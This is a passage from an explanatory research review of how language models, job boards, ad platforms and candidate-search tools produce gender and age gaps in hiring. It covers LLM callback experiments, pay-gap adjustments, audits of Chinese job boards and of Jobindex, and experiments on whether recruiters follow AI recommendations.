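The individual words in a posting, taken together, explained about half the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of choosing a woman, as measured on postings held back from the analysis. But many of these words reveal the occupation as well as the employer's style. Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs, so a word common in care postings may predict that the model will choose a woman without influencing that choice. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did not rewrite any postings, so their results cannot show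 whether changing the wording would change the choice.

The model's associations also matched human ones only loosely. Across words, Llama 3.1's association with women had a correlation of 0.095 with employers' requests for women and 0.158 with a higher share of female applicants. A word list based on human stereotypes could therefore miss much of the language that predicts a model's choices.

Instructions outside the posting had far larger effects. Llama 3.1 chose women 95% of the time when the prompt described it as imaginative and adventurous. This fell to 11% when the prompt described it as selfish and distrustful, although the model then refused to choose in almost two-thirds of cases. A platform that tests its postings but not its prompt could miss the main cause of a gender gap.

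### The pay of the jobs recommended to women

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also compared the advertised wages of jobs for which the models chose women with those of jobs for which they chose men. This comparison is misleading when a model almost always chooses one gender, so they adjusted each model's probability threshold for choosing a woman until women received half the callbacks.

After the adjustment, five of the six models chose women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and Granite, 13% for Qwen, 48% for Gemma and 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Before the adjustment, Ministral's gap favored women, but that result came from the few postings for which it chose a woman.

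For Llama 3.1, the unadjusted pay gap was only 3% to 4%, and it disappeared among jobs with the same occupation, location and contract type. The gap therefore arose because the model chose women for different kinds of job, not for lower-paid versions of the same job. In a recommendation system, this could reduce women's pay even if they received as many recommendations as men.

### What the evidence on age leaves open

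The evidence on age comes from tests that changed a search query, a candidate or a general question, not the wording of postings. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) comes closest to testing wording. It had GPT-4o judge how well advertisements matched search queries. For engineering jobs, the relevance score was 0.373 when the query mentioned "young adults" and 0.893 when it mentioned "people aged 22 to 35", although the two phrases describe nearly the same people. A test of age-coded postings would therefore need several phrases for each age group, because the result for one phrase might not hold for others.

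Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open-weight models a vacancy and two applicants from the same occupation, and had each model choose one to interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year, which implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model made every choice 20 times, with each applicant listed first half the time, so the order of the applicants could not produce the result.

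They also compared each base model, which has learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which has also been taught to follow instructions and give more useful answers. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. Like *D*, this figure is a difference of differences, but it compares stages of training instead of wordings. It measures how far post-training moved the choices against older applicants, not the full gap between older and younger ones.

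Post-training also made the models better at choosing the applicant whose skills and background fit the job, and made their choices more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. An older applicant rejected on one platform might therefore do little better on another that uses a different model.

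The vacancy stayed the same when the applicant's age changed, so *D* for wording is unknown. Adding "digital native" might widen the age gap, or it might lower everyone's score equally. Removing such phrases might not change the shift that Bone and colleagues found, because they built their vacancies from ordinary job titles and skills.

Testing whether a model agrees with general claims can give a different result. *BiasLab* (2026) measured how far ten models agreed with claims about older and younger workers in hiring, and nine leaned slightly toward older workers. Some of these models were not tested in *Monocultural Biases*, which may explain part of the difference. But a model can also reject a claim that younger workers are better and still choose the younger of two applicants.

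### When age and gender are linked

Wording about age could affect women and men differently if a model associates men with being older. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found this association in nine language models and in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (correlation 0.87).

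Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. It made women 1.6 years younger than men on average, according to Nature Asia, and when it rated the CVs, it gave older men higher scores than women. Quinn reports in *Are Hiring Algorithms Favouring Older Men Over Women?* that the pattern appeared whether the researchers supplied the names or ChatGPT generated them. ChatGPT also gave women less experience, so its ratings may partly reflect differences it had written into the CVs.

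This preference for older men seems to conflict with the shift against older applicants in *Monocultural Biases*, but the tasks differed. ChatGPT rated CVs it had written, in which age and experience varied together, while Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation year and the name. A word such as "experienced" or "junior" in a posting might signal gender as well as age. Guilbeault and colleagues studied roles, names and CVs rather than the wording of postings, so this remains a hypothesis.

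### Why the same prompt has to be repeated

Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, and this can look like bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, researchers had GPT-4o-mini recommend jobs for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. They compared the top five job titles using the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{\text{titles on both lists}}{\text{different titles on either list}}$$

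If two lists of five share three titles, there are seven different titles, and *J* is 3/7, or 0.43. The average *J* for the male and female versions was 0.372, so the lists typically shared fewer than three titles. Gender seems to have had a large effect.

The researchers then ran a smaller test with eight CVs, submitting each prompt twice. The two lists returned for an identical prompt had an average overlap of 0.517, while the lists for male and female versions of the same CVs had an overlap of 0.527. Changing the gender therefore altered the lists no more than repeating the prompt did.

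This baseline covers only one model, and its eight CVs were not from the main study, so subtracting 0.517 from 0.372 would not give the effect of gender. The baseline also cannot rule out a small effect. But it shows that a low overlap is weak evidence of bias unless researchers know how much the answers vary anyway.

Random variation matters less for an average over many CVs, because increases and decreases mostly cancel out. The same researchers had five models estimate salaries, each in two recruiter roles. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

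Part of this gap came from the wording of the CVs. The researchers took 300 CVs and swapped the descriptions between the male and female versions, so that some men were described as "empathetic" and some women as "decisive". Descriptions written for men raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested, even when the name and pronouns stayed the same. Changing only the name and pronouns to male raised it significantly in four. Gender-coded wording can therefore affect a model's judgment separately from a candidate's gender, though these prompts included no job posting.

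Kitahara and Yamaguchi used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer each time, which removes most of the variation in answers when a prompt is repeated. A stable answer can still depend on an irrelevant detail. Ministral's choices, for example, depended on the order of two names. Like the age test proposed earlier, a test of posting wording therefore needs a control edit, such as listing the same requirements in a different order. If replacing "competitive" with "supportive" changes the gap between women and men by 0.5 points, but reordering the requirements often changes it by 0.4 points, the result is only weak evidence that the word "competitive" affects the gap.

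## What audits of live job recommendations have found

Live job boards keep their ranking methods secret and may combine several, so outsiders can only create profiles, publish them and record which postings the board recommends. They can't choose the prompt or rewrite the posting, as researchers can when they test a language model. Zhang and Kuhn audited China's four largest job boards this way. Together, the boards have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. Zhang and Kuhn know of no earlier outside audit of the postings that job boards show people.

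### How the Chinese audit worked

On each board, Zhang and Kuhn chose 35 job types, each combining an industry with an occupation, such as sales manager at an internet company. They picked types with many vacancies and included mostly female, mostly male and mixed occupations at junior, middle and senior levels. For each type, they created a younger pair and an older pair of profiles in each of four cities, making 280 pairs (560 profiles) per board and 1,120 pairs in all.

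The man and woman in each pair were identical except for name and declared gender. Both already had a job and wanted another of the same type in the same city. The boards generate CVs from the fields a job seeker fills in, so the two CVs could not differ in style, unlike the women's and men's CVs in some of the tests with synthetic CVs.

The audit ran from July 2020 to April 2021, and each pair went through the same steps:

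1. Both profiles went public at the same moment. Zhang and Kuhn immediately recorded up to 100 recommended postings for each, before either profile had viewed or applied for anything.
2. Two weeks later, they recorded how often recruiters had viewed each profile and which 10 postings topped each list. Each profile applied to its own top 10, and Zhang and Kuhn then refreshed the page and recorded 10 more.
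3. They repeated the second step twice, at two-week intervals.
4. After two more weeks, they counted recruiters' views for the last time.

Each profile applied for 30 jobs in total. Both profiles in a pair always applied for the jobs the board listed first, so differences between the women's and men's recommendations could not come from different job preferences. The main analysis uses about 80 recommendations per profile, 20 from the first round and 20 from each of the next three.

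### Small gaps in pay, larger ones in wording

The boards recommended mostly the same postings to both members of a pair, with an overlap of 87.6%, or about 70 postings in a list of 80. The overlap ranged from 84% on one board to 92% on another. The order differed much more, with different postings in 61% of positions.

The table compares the woman's recommendations with the man's. The first column of results covers postings that only one of them received, and the second covers all recommendations.

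| Characteristic | Postings only one received | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience required | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Employer with 1,000 or more workers | about 7% less likely | about 1% less likely |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

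The second column is smaller because the shared postings have no gap. For pay, 12.4% of 1.54% is about 0.2%, or roughly 390 yuan a year on jobs that advertised about 206,000 yuan on average. Education requirements did not differ significantly. The gaps in experience and employer size were large enough to account for the whole pay gap.

Zhang and Kuhn compared the 172 most common words and short phrases in the postings. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 36 that were more common in postings only the woman received and 22 that were more common in those only the man received. "Figure", a reference to body shape, had the largest gap, at 18 percentage points. Women's postings also more often contained "careful", "patient", "assist" and "marriage leave", while men's more often contained "leadership", "work under pressure" and "commission".

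Zhang and Kuhn then checked each word against four outside sources: published word lists (including the one by Gaucher and colleagues), a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, a Chinese survey and ChatGPT. A word scored one point for each source that linked it to women, so "patient" scored 4. A posting's female content is the sum of its words' scores, and its male content is calculated the same way. "Data" and "negotiation" were exceptions to the pattern, as they were more common in women's postings although three of the four sources class them as male.

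The figure of 0.58 depends on the choice of words. Zhang and Kuhn calculated it from the 58 words they had already found to be more common for one gender, and choosing words this way tends to exaggerate the size of a gap. With all 172 words, the figure fell to 0.41. It ranged from 0.34 with the published lists alone to 0.66 with ChatGPT's list alone. But the gap was in the same direction every time, and it appeared on all four boards.

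The result for male content is less robust. Zhang and Kuhn write that men received more of it on all four boards, but for one board they estimate that the postings women received had 0.10 standard deviations more male content than those men received.

Female content was also much better than pay, education, experience and employer size combined at predicting which member of a pair had received a posting. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that employers and readers treat male traits as the default, so female ones stand out. If the boards use TF-IDF, they could also give a rare phrase like "maternity leave" more weight than a common one.

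### Why the audit does not isolate wording

The audit varied the job seeker but not the postings, so it cannot measure *D*, the effect of a change in wording on the gap between women and men. The postings that reached only women may have used different words because they were for different jobs. Although both members of a pair wanted the same occupation, only a third of the recommended job titles contained that occupation's full name. If a board sends women slightly more administrative jobs, women will also see "assist" and "patient" more often, even if the board's model gives those words no weight.

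Many of the words also describe actual working conditions. Postings recommended to women more often offered flexible hours and an eight-hour day, while those recommended to men more often involved overtime and long trips. Zhang and Kuhn point out that the boards are in effect using gender to guess who wants such conditions. This saves time for women who want flexible hours but makes the search harder for those who would rather earn commission. They suggest that boards ask job seekers directly about these preferences.

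The gaps are small partly because each pair had the same job history and the same goal, so the audit could detect steering only within a narrow occupation. Real women and men often have different past jobs, and a recommender that relies on those jobs could show them lists that differ much more, an effect the audit does not measure.

### What the first round shows about gender

The first round is the strongest part of the audit because the boards could use only content-based matching, and the two profiles differed only in gender and name.

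A difference between the two lists would not by itself show that the boards used gender, because two men with identical profiles could also receive different lists. Boards often spread good vacancies across many job seekers, and the supply of jobs can change between requests. The audit had no pairs of identical men to show how much lists vary by chance. But postings with female content would not consistently go to women by chance.

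In the first round, the postings that only the woman received had 0.55 standard deviations more female content than those only the man received, and they asked for 0.17 fewer years of experience. Both gaps are nearly the same as in the full audit. The pay gap was also similar in size, but the first-round sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that content-based matching produced essentially all the gaps and that it used declared gender. The boards could have inferred gender from names instead, but they had little reason to, because every profile stated a gender.

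At this stage, a job board can use gender when it compares the profile with the text of postings, as in the embedding models described earlier. It can also use gender to find existing job seekers with similar profiles, then recommend the jobs they applied for or the jobs of recruiters who liked them. If gender counts toward similarity, a new female profile would receive the jobs that other women chose, regardless of the postings' wording. The first-round results don't show which of these methods a board uses.

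Employers' hidden gender preferences could also explain why the lists differ. Zhang (2021), in *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, an earlier version of the audit, explains that Chinese platforms let employers state a preferred gender without showing it to job seekers. A simple rule could then withhold the posting from everyone else. Zhang doubts that this explains much. On one board, fewer than 1% of jobs had a stated gender preference in 2018, and the lists did not differ more in occupations dominated by one gender, where such preferences would be most likely.

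### Recruiters' views and later applications

The lists differed more over time. Zhang and Kuhn compared only the top 10 each time and found that 9.7% of postings differed within a pair in the first round. The share was 12.2% two weeks later, before any applications, and 17.6% after the last applications.

The first jump was the largest, and recruiters are the most likely cause. They could already search for and open the profiles, and they viewed a pair about 16 times in those two weeks. For every 10 additional views a pair received, its lists later differed by about one more posting per 100. Part of this link probably reflects the job market, since occupations with many vacancies have more recruiters looking and more jobs to recommend. The link was weaker but still clear when Zhang and Kuhn compared pairs within the same job type and board.

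Job lists can become less similar without becoming more stereotyped. Over the six weeks, the gaps in pay, experience, education, employer size and male content showed no clear trend. Only the gap in female content grew, from just over 0.04 standard deviations across all top-10 recommendations to just over 0.10. This gap was slightly larger when the woman's profile had more views, which could happen if recruiters for assistant jobs were especially likely to open women's profiles. Recruiters viewed men's profiles 11.5% more often overall, but pairs with a bigger difference in views did not have a bigger difference in the kinds of jobs recommended.

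The evidence that the profiles' own applications widened the gap is weaker. The feedback loop described earlier would widen it, because each profile kept applying for the jobs at the top of its list, but recruiters' reactions could also have done so. To separate the two effects, Zhang and Kuhn compared the recommendations immediately before and after each batch of 10 applications, when recruiters had only seconds to respond. The share of differing postings rose by 1.1 percentage points, but the gap in female content did not change significantly. This test does not rule out a slower effect, because boards may take longer than a few seconds to use new applications.

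The earlier version of Zhang's paper shows a larger change, with the share of differing postings rising from 7.7% to 18.4%, but it compares up to 100 recommendations from the first round with only 20 from each later round. The later version compares lists of equal length, so its figures are a better guide to the trend.

Real job seekers would not apply for the top 10 jobs every time. If a woman ignores assistant jobs and applies for management jobs, the board could show her more management jobs. Someone who prefers stereotypical jobs could make the list even more stereotypical.

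### What the audit found for younger and older profiles

The audit provides little information about age bias, although half of its profiles were "older". Zhang and Kuhn included older profiles because Helleseter, Kuhn and Shen had found that Chinese employers' preferences shift from women toward men as they ask for older workers. Zhang and Kuhn therefore compared women with men at each age, and do not report how recommendations differed between younger and older profiles.

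The gender differences were similar at both ages, except that the gap in required experience was larger for older pairs. Among younger pairs, 12.6% of postings differed, compared with 12.2% among older pairs, and the gender gap in pay was almost identical. Zhang's earlier version also found slightly more differing postings for younger pairs and a clearer experience gap for older ones.

In the earlier version, postings that only women received were more likely to ask for someone under 35. If this result were reliable, it would mean that job boards steer women toward employers who exclude older workers. But the later version included "age below 35" among the 172 words it tested and did not list it among those that differ by gender. The later version used a stricter correction for multiple tests and fewer recommendations from the first round, so the earlier result may have been a chance finding.

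Comparing the younger and older lists would not show whether there was age bias either, because the profiles also differed in experience and pay. The "older" job seekers were only 35 or 36, while the experiments on age-coded wording and callbacks mostly concern people over 40 or 50.

### How far the results apply where using gender is unlawful

All four boards require job seekers to choose "male" or "female", and Zhang and Kuhn note that China does not explicitly prohibit matching algorithms from using the answer. A board in a country that prohibits this would probably leave the field out of its model. That would remove the main cause of the gaps in the Chinese audit, although the model might still respond to names.

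If the board also removed names, an audit like this one should find no consistent gap. The board could still treat real women and men differently, because their profiles can contain proxies for gender, such as past job titles, which Zhang and Kuhn deliberately kept the same within each pair. An audit in such a country would also have to vary realistic proxies, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of gender.

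Recruiters' behavior can also bias job recommendations by gender, even if the model isn't given gender as an input. A recruiter who sees a woman's name may be more likely to open her profile for an assistant job, and a job board that learns from which profiles recruiters open would then recommend more assistant jobs to her.

Chinese employers often ask for an attractive appearance in job postings, and "figure" was the word that differed most between women's and men's postings. Where employers rarely make such requests, a model would have fewer strong gender signals to match, so the size of the gaps in China is a poor guide to their size in Europe or North America.

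### Early audits of job ads on social networks

Evidence from outside China comes mainly from job ads, postings that an employer pays a platform to display. The employer chooses an audience, and the platform determines who in that audience sees the ad.

Zhang describes two audits of Facebook from 2019. Lambrecht and Tucker ran an ad about careers in science and technology that was open to both women and men, and 20% more men than women saw it. They traced the gap to the auction for advertising space. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad that bids the same amount for everyone wins fewer auctions to reach women. The gap could therefore arise even if no stereotype about who belongs in science were built into the platform.

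Ali and colleagues ran ads for different jobs with identical targeting. Facebook showed the lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and the cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. Higher auction prices for reaching women are unlikely to explain both results, since they should have reduced the share of women in both audiences. Facebook was aiming for clicks, and it probably predicted that women and men would click on different jobs.

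These audits could not control for qualifications. For example, fewer women than men may have had the experience for lumber work. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this by comparing ads for jobs that need similar skills but have different gender mixes, such as selling jewelry and selling cars. If a platform considers only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of both audiences. They found a gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

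### Warmth and competence in 22 European countries

The early audits compared jobs. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir, whose analysis of Dutch postings appeared earlier, also scored the language of job ads in 22 European countries for warmth and competence. The study combined these scores with each ad's reach, the number of people who saw it at least once.

Ads that emphasized warmth reached more women and more younger users than ads that emphasized competence, which reached more men and more older users. The age pattern matches the one in the Dutch postings and is again the opposite of the general stereotype. If the wording itself causes this pattern, an employer who removed competence words to attract older people could reach fewer of them.

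The pattern was weaker for both gender and age in more individualistic countries. In countries with stronger norms of economic equality, delivery followed general social stereotypes more closely, so the age pattern was reversed. These comparisons cover only 22 countries, which also differ in language, wealth and the jobs employers advertise online.

The published summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and the full chapter by Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir is under embargo until April 2028. A 1 percentage point difference in reach would matter much less than a 20 point difference, so for now the study is evidence of a pattern but doesn't establish that the problem is large.

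### Why delivery data cannot isolate the algorithm

Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir interprets the results as a sign that delivery systems infer whom to target from subtle features of the text. This is plausible, but the study observed existing ads without changing their wording, so the jobs themselves could explain the pattern rather than the wording.

Suppose nursing ads reach audiences that are 70% women and engineering ads reach audiences that are 30% women, whatever their wording. There are 100 ads of each kind, and each ad reaches the same number of people. If 80 of the nursing ads and 20 of the engineering ads emphasize warmth, and the rest emphasize competence, the totals are as follows.

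| Wording | Nursing ads | Engineering ads | Women's share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 80 | 20 | 62% |
| Competence | 20 | 80 | 38% |

The gap is 24 percentage points even though wording has no effect. The same could happen with age if ads with competence wording tend to be for senior jobs. Comparing ads within the same occupation and level would remove much of this problem.

Employers can also affect reach by selecting different audiences or spending more on some ads. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir had no data on spending or on impressions, the number of times an ad appeared. Two ads can each reach 1,000 women even if one appears to each woman once and the other appears ten times.

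Users' behavior is harder to separate from the algorithm's, even in an experiment. If an employer ran two versions of the same ad with the same budget and audience, the job could not explain a difference in reach. But if women clicked more often on the version with warmth-related wording, a platform that aims for clicks would show that version to more women. The wording would then have caused the gap through both the users and the algorithm. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir acknowledges that the role of engagement remains to be studied.

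The first round of the Chinese audit suggests that researchers could run both versions of an ad and record who sees each one before anyone clicks. A gap at that point would have to come from the platform's predictions based on the text, while any later growth in the gap could come from users' responses. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many ads, because a gap in the first few hundred views of a single ad could easily arise by chance.

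## When the posting is used to search for candidates

Instead of waiting for applicants, a recruiter can search a database of CVs and contact suitable people, including some who have never seen the posting. The posting's wording can't put off people who haven't seen it, but it can affect whether the recruiter finds them.

### Typed searches and postings as queries

To fill the regional sales job, a recruiter might type "sales manager" and "pricing", choose a location and set a filter for five years of experience. An adjective in the posting, such as "competitive", then affects the search only if the recruiter types it or if it changes their impression of the job and so what else they type.

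When the posting is the query, nobody chooses which of its words to search for. The model compares the text with each CV, so an adjective can affect the score along with the real requirements. A filter for five years of experience removes everyone with four, but a model can still score them highly if they fit the job well in other ways. A filter can therefore cause stronger age bias. If a recruiter copies "no more than 7 years" from a posting into a filter, most older candidates are removed before any ranking.

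Outside audits have mostly examined typed searches. *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018) examined results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities from Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. The data covered 855,000 candidates, according to the research blog beSpacific. The researchers measured how well the keywords in each candidate's job title and skills matched the search, because unequal matches could explain a gap in rank between women and men.

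In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited the tool recruiters use to search LinkedIn's members. They ran identical queries on five consecutive days and inferred each person's gender and race. For many queries, minority groups were under-represented near the top of the results. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day than others', so a recruiter who repeats a search may no longer find the same person.

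These gaps appeared even though LinkedIn had reported in 2019 that it re-ranks results to balance gender. Some imbalance near the top is unavoidable, because a single first result cannot be 30% female even if women are 30% of the matching candidates. LinkedIn's score also combines an estimate of whether a person is qualified with an estimate of whether they will reply to a recruiter, so a gap could arise between equally qualified people. Neither audit used a posting as the query, so they cannot show how a posting's wording affects the results.

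### Manual search and AI recommendations at Jobindex

Jobindex, the Danish job portal, uses both search and recommendation. Its recruiters type searches into a conventional search engine with no AI ranking. Since 2023, they have also received a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job. A cross-encoder generates this list by processing the posting together with each CV. Recruiters can check the list before searching, or skip it.

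Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters skipped the recommendations for 21,695 jobs and checked them for the other 37,070. They contacted about 23 people per job. To estimate what would happen without recruiters, Kaya and Bogers took as many people from the top of each AI list as the recruiter had contacted for that job.

The selection-rate ratio of women to men for these top recommendations was 0.699. If the model picked 10 of every 1,000 men in the database, it picked about 7 of every 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.813 for people recruiters contacted after only searching manually, and 0.854 when recruiters checked the recommendations and also searched. The table shows how the ratio changed as recruiters narrowed their choices.

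| Stage | Manual search only | Checked jobs: from the AI list | Checked jobs: from later searches | Checked jobs: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

Women were under-represented at every stage, but less so among the people recruiters contacted than among those they viewed. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention to each candidate made the selection fairer. They also suggest recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse list. Search results at Jobindex do not show names, photos or gender, so to balance their lists by gender, recruiters would have had to guess it from other details.

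Only the 0.813 figure includes a recruiter's judgment, so comparing it with the model's 0.699 overstates how much worse the model did than the search engine. The two methods were closer before recruiters made their choices, with a ratio of 0.642 for the full AI list of 100 people and 0.687 for the roughly 100 people recruiters viewed in a typical manual search. They were also close afterward, at 0.791 for people contacted from the AI list and 0.813 for those contacted through manual search alone. With both methods, most of the improvement came from the recruiters' choices.

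Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from data collected when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. Its training data came from the replies of people recruiters had contacted, so it had no examples of how the people they overlooked would have replied.

### Why the combined method may not be fairer

Recruiters chose whether to check the recommendations for each job, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The jobs in the two groups therefore differed, which may explain the difference between 0.854 and 0.813.

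The model's own lists can be used to test this, because the model produced one for every job, even when the recruiter skipped it. The average ratio for the full lists was 0.659 in checked jobs and 0.642 in all jobs. Since checked jobs were 63% of the total, the average for skipped jobs must have been about 0.61. This estimate is approximate because the published figures are averages of monthly ratios. The same calculation for the top recommendations gives 0.71 for checked jobs and about 0.68 for skipped ones.

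The checked jobs were therefore about 0.03 to 0.05 more favorable to women before any recruiter had acted. The combined method's advantage is 0.041, so the choice of jobs could explain most or all of it. Kaya and Bogers report an advantage of 0.063, but that is the difference between the 0.876 for later searches and the 0.813 for manual search alone.

Another possible explanation for the 0.876 is that recruiters have less reason to look for people they have already contacted from the AI list. If that list supplies many of the suitable men, the people recruiters add later will include more women, even if recruiters search as before. Jobindex could test whether checking the list changes how recruiters search by showing it for a random half of jobs.

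The overall ratio also depends on which jobs employers want to fill, because it compares the people selected with all the CVs online. If most of these jobs are in male-dominated fields, the ratio can fall well below 1 even when recruiters treat women and men equally within each field.

Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by calculating the ratio of contacted candidates within each of 87 job categories. Men were still over-represented in about 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women. Both male-dominated and female-dominated fields had exceptions, including executive management (1.39) and medical secretaries (2.43). The mix of jobs therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, but candidates in the same category may not be qualified for the same jobs. A ratio of 0.59 could mean that recruiters overlooked qualified female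 electricians, or that women in that category were less likely to have the required certificate or want the work.

The gender ratio can also change even when the model and the recruiters' behavior stay the same. The ratio for the top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, or nearly 0.06 over the study, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers think the mix of people in the database may have changed.

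None of these figures measures the effect of wording, because Kaya and Bogers did not vary the postings. The cross-encoder's input includes adjectives that a recruiter would probably leave out of a typed search, so wording could explain part of the model's lower ratio. Jobindex already has the CVs and the model, so it could measure *D*, the effect of wording on the gender gap, without contacting anyone.

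### Searching with a title or a full description

*Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project-Based Recruitment* (Dey and Jensen, 2026), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, did vary how much of the posting the software used. This small study tested a search tool for Plant Supervision, a Danish firm that recruits engineers and project supervisors. Dey and Jensen had a language model write 485 pairs of synthetic CVs based on real ones. The two CVs in each pair described the same career, but the "male" version had an assertive style and the "female" version a communal one.

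Dey and Jensen then searched for the 10 best-matching CVs for each of 21 jobs, first with only the job title and then with the full description. They used the embedding model MPNet and removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the CVs.

| Query | Places for men's CVs | Places for women's CVs | Ratio | Women's average rank compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 113 | 97 | 0.858 | 0.68 places lower |
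| Full description | 102 | 108 | 1.059 | 0.13 places lower |

Dey and Jensen conclude that full descriptions significantly reduce bias because they let the model match candidates on actual requirements. This is plausible, since a title such as "Commissioning Engineer" leaves a model to rely mostly on its associations with the occupation. But the difference was 11 of the 210 places, which could easily arise by chance. Another of their tests suggests the opposite. The distributions of women's and men's similarity scores differed significantly with the full description (p = 0.017) but not with the title alone (p = 0.822).

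The choice of embedding model mattered far more. With full descriptions, a smaller model called MiniLM gave 64 places to women's versions and 146 to men's, a ratio of 0.438, when it embedded each section of the CV separately. The careers were identical.

Dey and Jensen also tested CVs with stronger differences in style. With MPNet and full descriptions, the ratio rose from 1.059 to 1.360 for moderate differences and 1.763 for large ones, so the women's versions increasingly came out ahead. The model may have been matching the format or level of detail rather than favoring communal language. In the most contrasting examples, the men's CVs consist of fragments such as "Pyrolysis. Cement.", while the women's have full sentences and more personal detail.

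A full description also adds skills, duties, adjectives and other details all at once, so the thesis cannot show whether the word "competitive" in a posting affects women and men differently.

### What happens when a platform stops asking for gender and age

In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender and age, to prevent recruiters from taking them into account. It also removed names and photos from search results. This protects candidates from some kinds of bias but makes an audit harder, because the auditor no longer knows which group each person belongs to.

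Kaya and Bogers inferred missing genders from first names. They used about 600,000 records in which people had given both a name and a gender, and assigned each person with a missing gender the one most often reported for their first name.

Kaya and Bogers tested the name-based method on people whose gender they already knew. It classified 94.5% of them, almost always correctly. It worked less often in the actual database, where gender remained unknown for 22.6% of all CVs, or more than a third of the people who had not reported a gender. The method cannot classify people who leave out their name or whose name is missing from the records. Kaya and Bogers found the same trends when they used only self-reported gender, so mistakes in inferring gender from names probably do not explain their main results.

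Removing names from CVs may not hide gender from a model. Dey and Jensen trained a simple classifier to distinguish the male and female versions of their anonymized CVs from their embeddings. Its accuracy was 97% with MiniLM embeddings, 84% with BGE-Large and 61% with MPNet, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also prompted three language models to classify the gender of 40 anonymized CVs. The best model correctly labeled 19 of the 20 male versions but only 9 of the 20 female ones, so it mostly answered "male".

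Dey and Jensen had told a language model to write the two versions in different styles, and the classifier learned to tell those styles apart. The 97% is therefore not an estimate of how easily a model could identify real women and men, since many women write assertive CVs and many men write communal ones. The test does show that an embedding can preserve a difference in style after all the names and pronouns are removed. A posting worded like one of the styles could then match CVs in that style better than CVs in the other.

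Age is harder to audit than gender because a first name indicates it much less reliably, and Kaya and Bogers leave age for future research. An auditor could include only people who had reported their age before September 2021, but this would leave out most of the youngest workers. Someone who joined at 20 just before that date would have been about 24 by the end of the study.

The auditor could instead estimate age from a graduation year or the date of a first job. This would underestimate the age of people who studied late in life and of older people who list only their recent jobs. If older people leave out earlier jobs because they fear discrimination, the audit would place some of those most concerned about age bias in the wrong age group.

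Recruiters at Jobindex can still see education and work experience in the search results, and they can filter by experience. Age can therefore still influence a search after the platform stops recording it. To check for this, a platform could collect ages only for audits and keep them from both recruiters and the ranking model.

### How people choose between recommended candidates

Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir ran an experiment that varied both the wording of job postings and the AI recommendation. The 873 participants, who make hiring decisions in the United Kingdom and the United States, read postings that emphasized either warmth or competence and repeatedly chose between two candidates. One candidate fit the gender stereotype, and the other did not but was more qualified. Sometimes an AI tool recommended one of them.

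Participants more often chose the better-qualified candidate, but did not rate them higher overall. They also chose women more often than men, whether or not the woman was better qualified or fit the stereotype. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir notes that questions about gender bias at the start may have led participants to favor women, or at least to want to appear fair. This makes it hard to tell how much the wording of the postings affected their choices.

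An AI recommendation made people more likely to choose a candidate, but again did not raise the candidate's rating. The preference for recommended candidates disappeared when the recommendations were biased. Participants who were more accepting of AI hiring tools also did not show this preference, which Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir interprets as a sign that they used the tools more thoughtfully.

Participants could reject a recommendation based on the stereotype without noticing any bias, because it favored the less qualified candidate. Their choices therefore do not show that people can recognize and reject biased recommendations. In a University of Washington experiment on race, where the candidates were equally qualified, the 528 participants mostly followed the AI's racial preferences, even when these were moderate, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

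The Washington experiment is probably closer to how wording affects a candidate search, since a word like "competitive" is most likely to reorder candidates whose scores are already close. A recruiter comparing their CVs would have little reason to question the order.

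## Rewriting the posting

An employer can remove a word like "competitive" from a posting before any applicant, recruiter or model reads it. In a full rewrite, the employer deletes explicit requests for a gender or age group, replaces coded wording with a description of the work, and separates essential requirements from optional ones.

Explicit requests are the clearest case, because language models usually followed them in the tests by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi.

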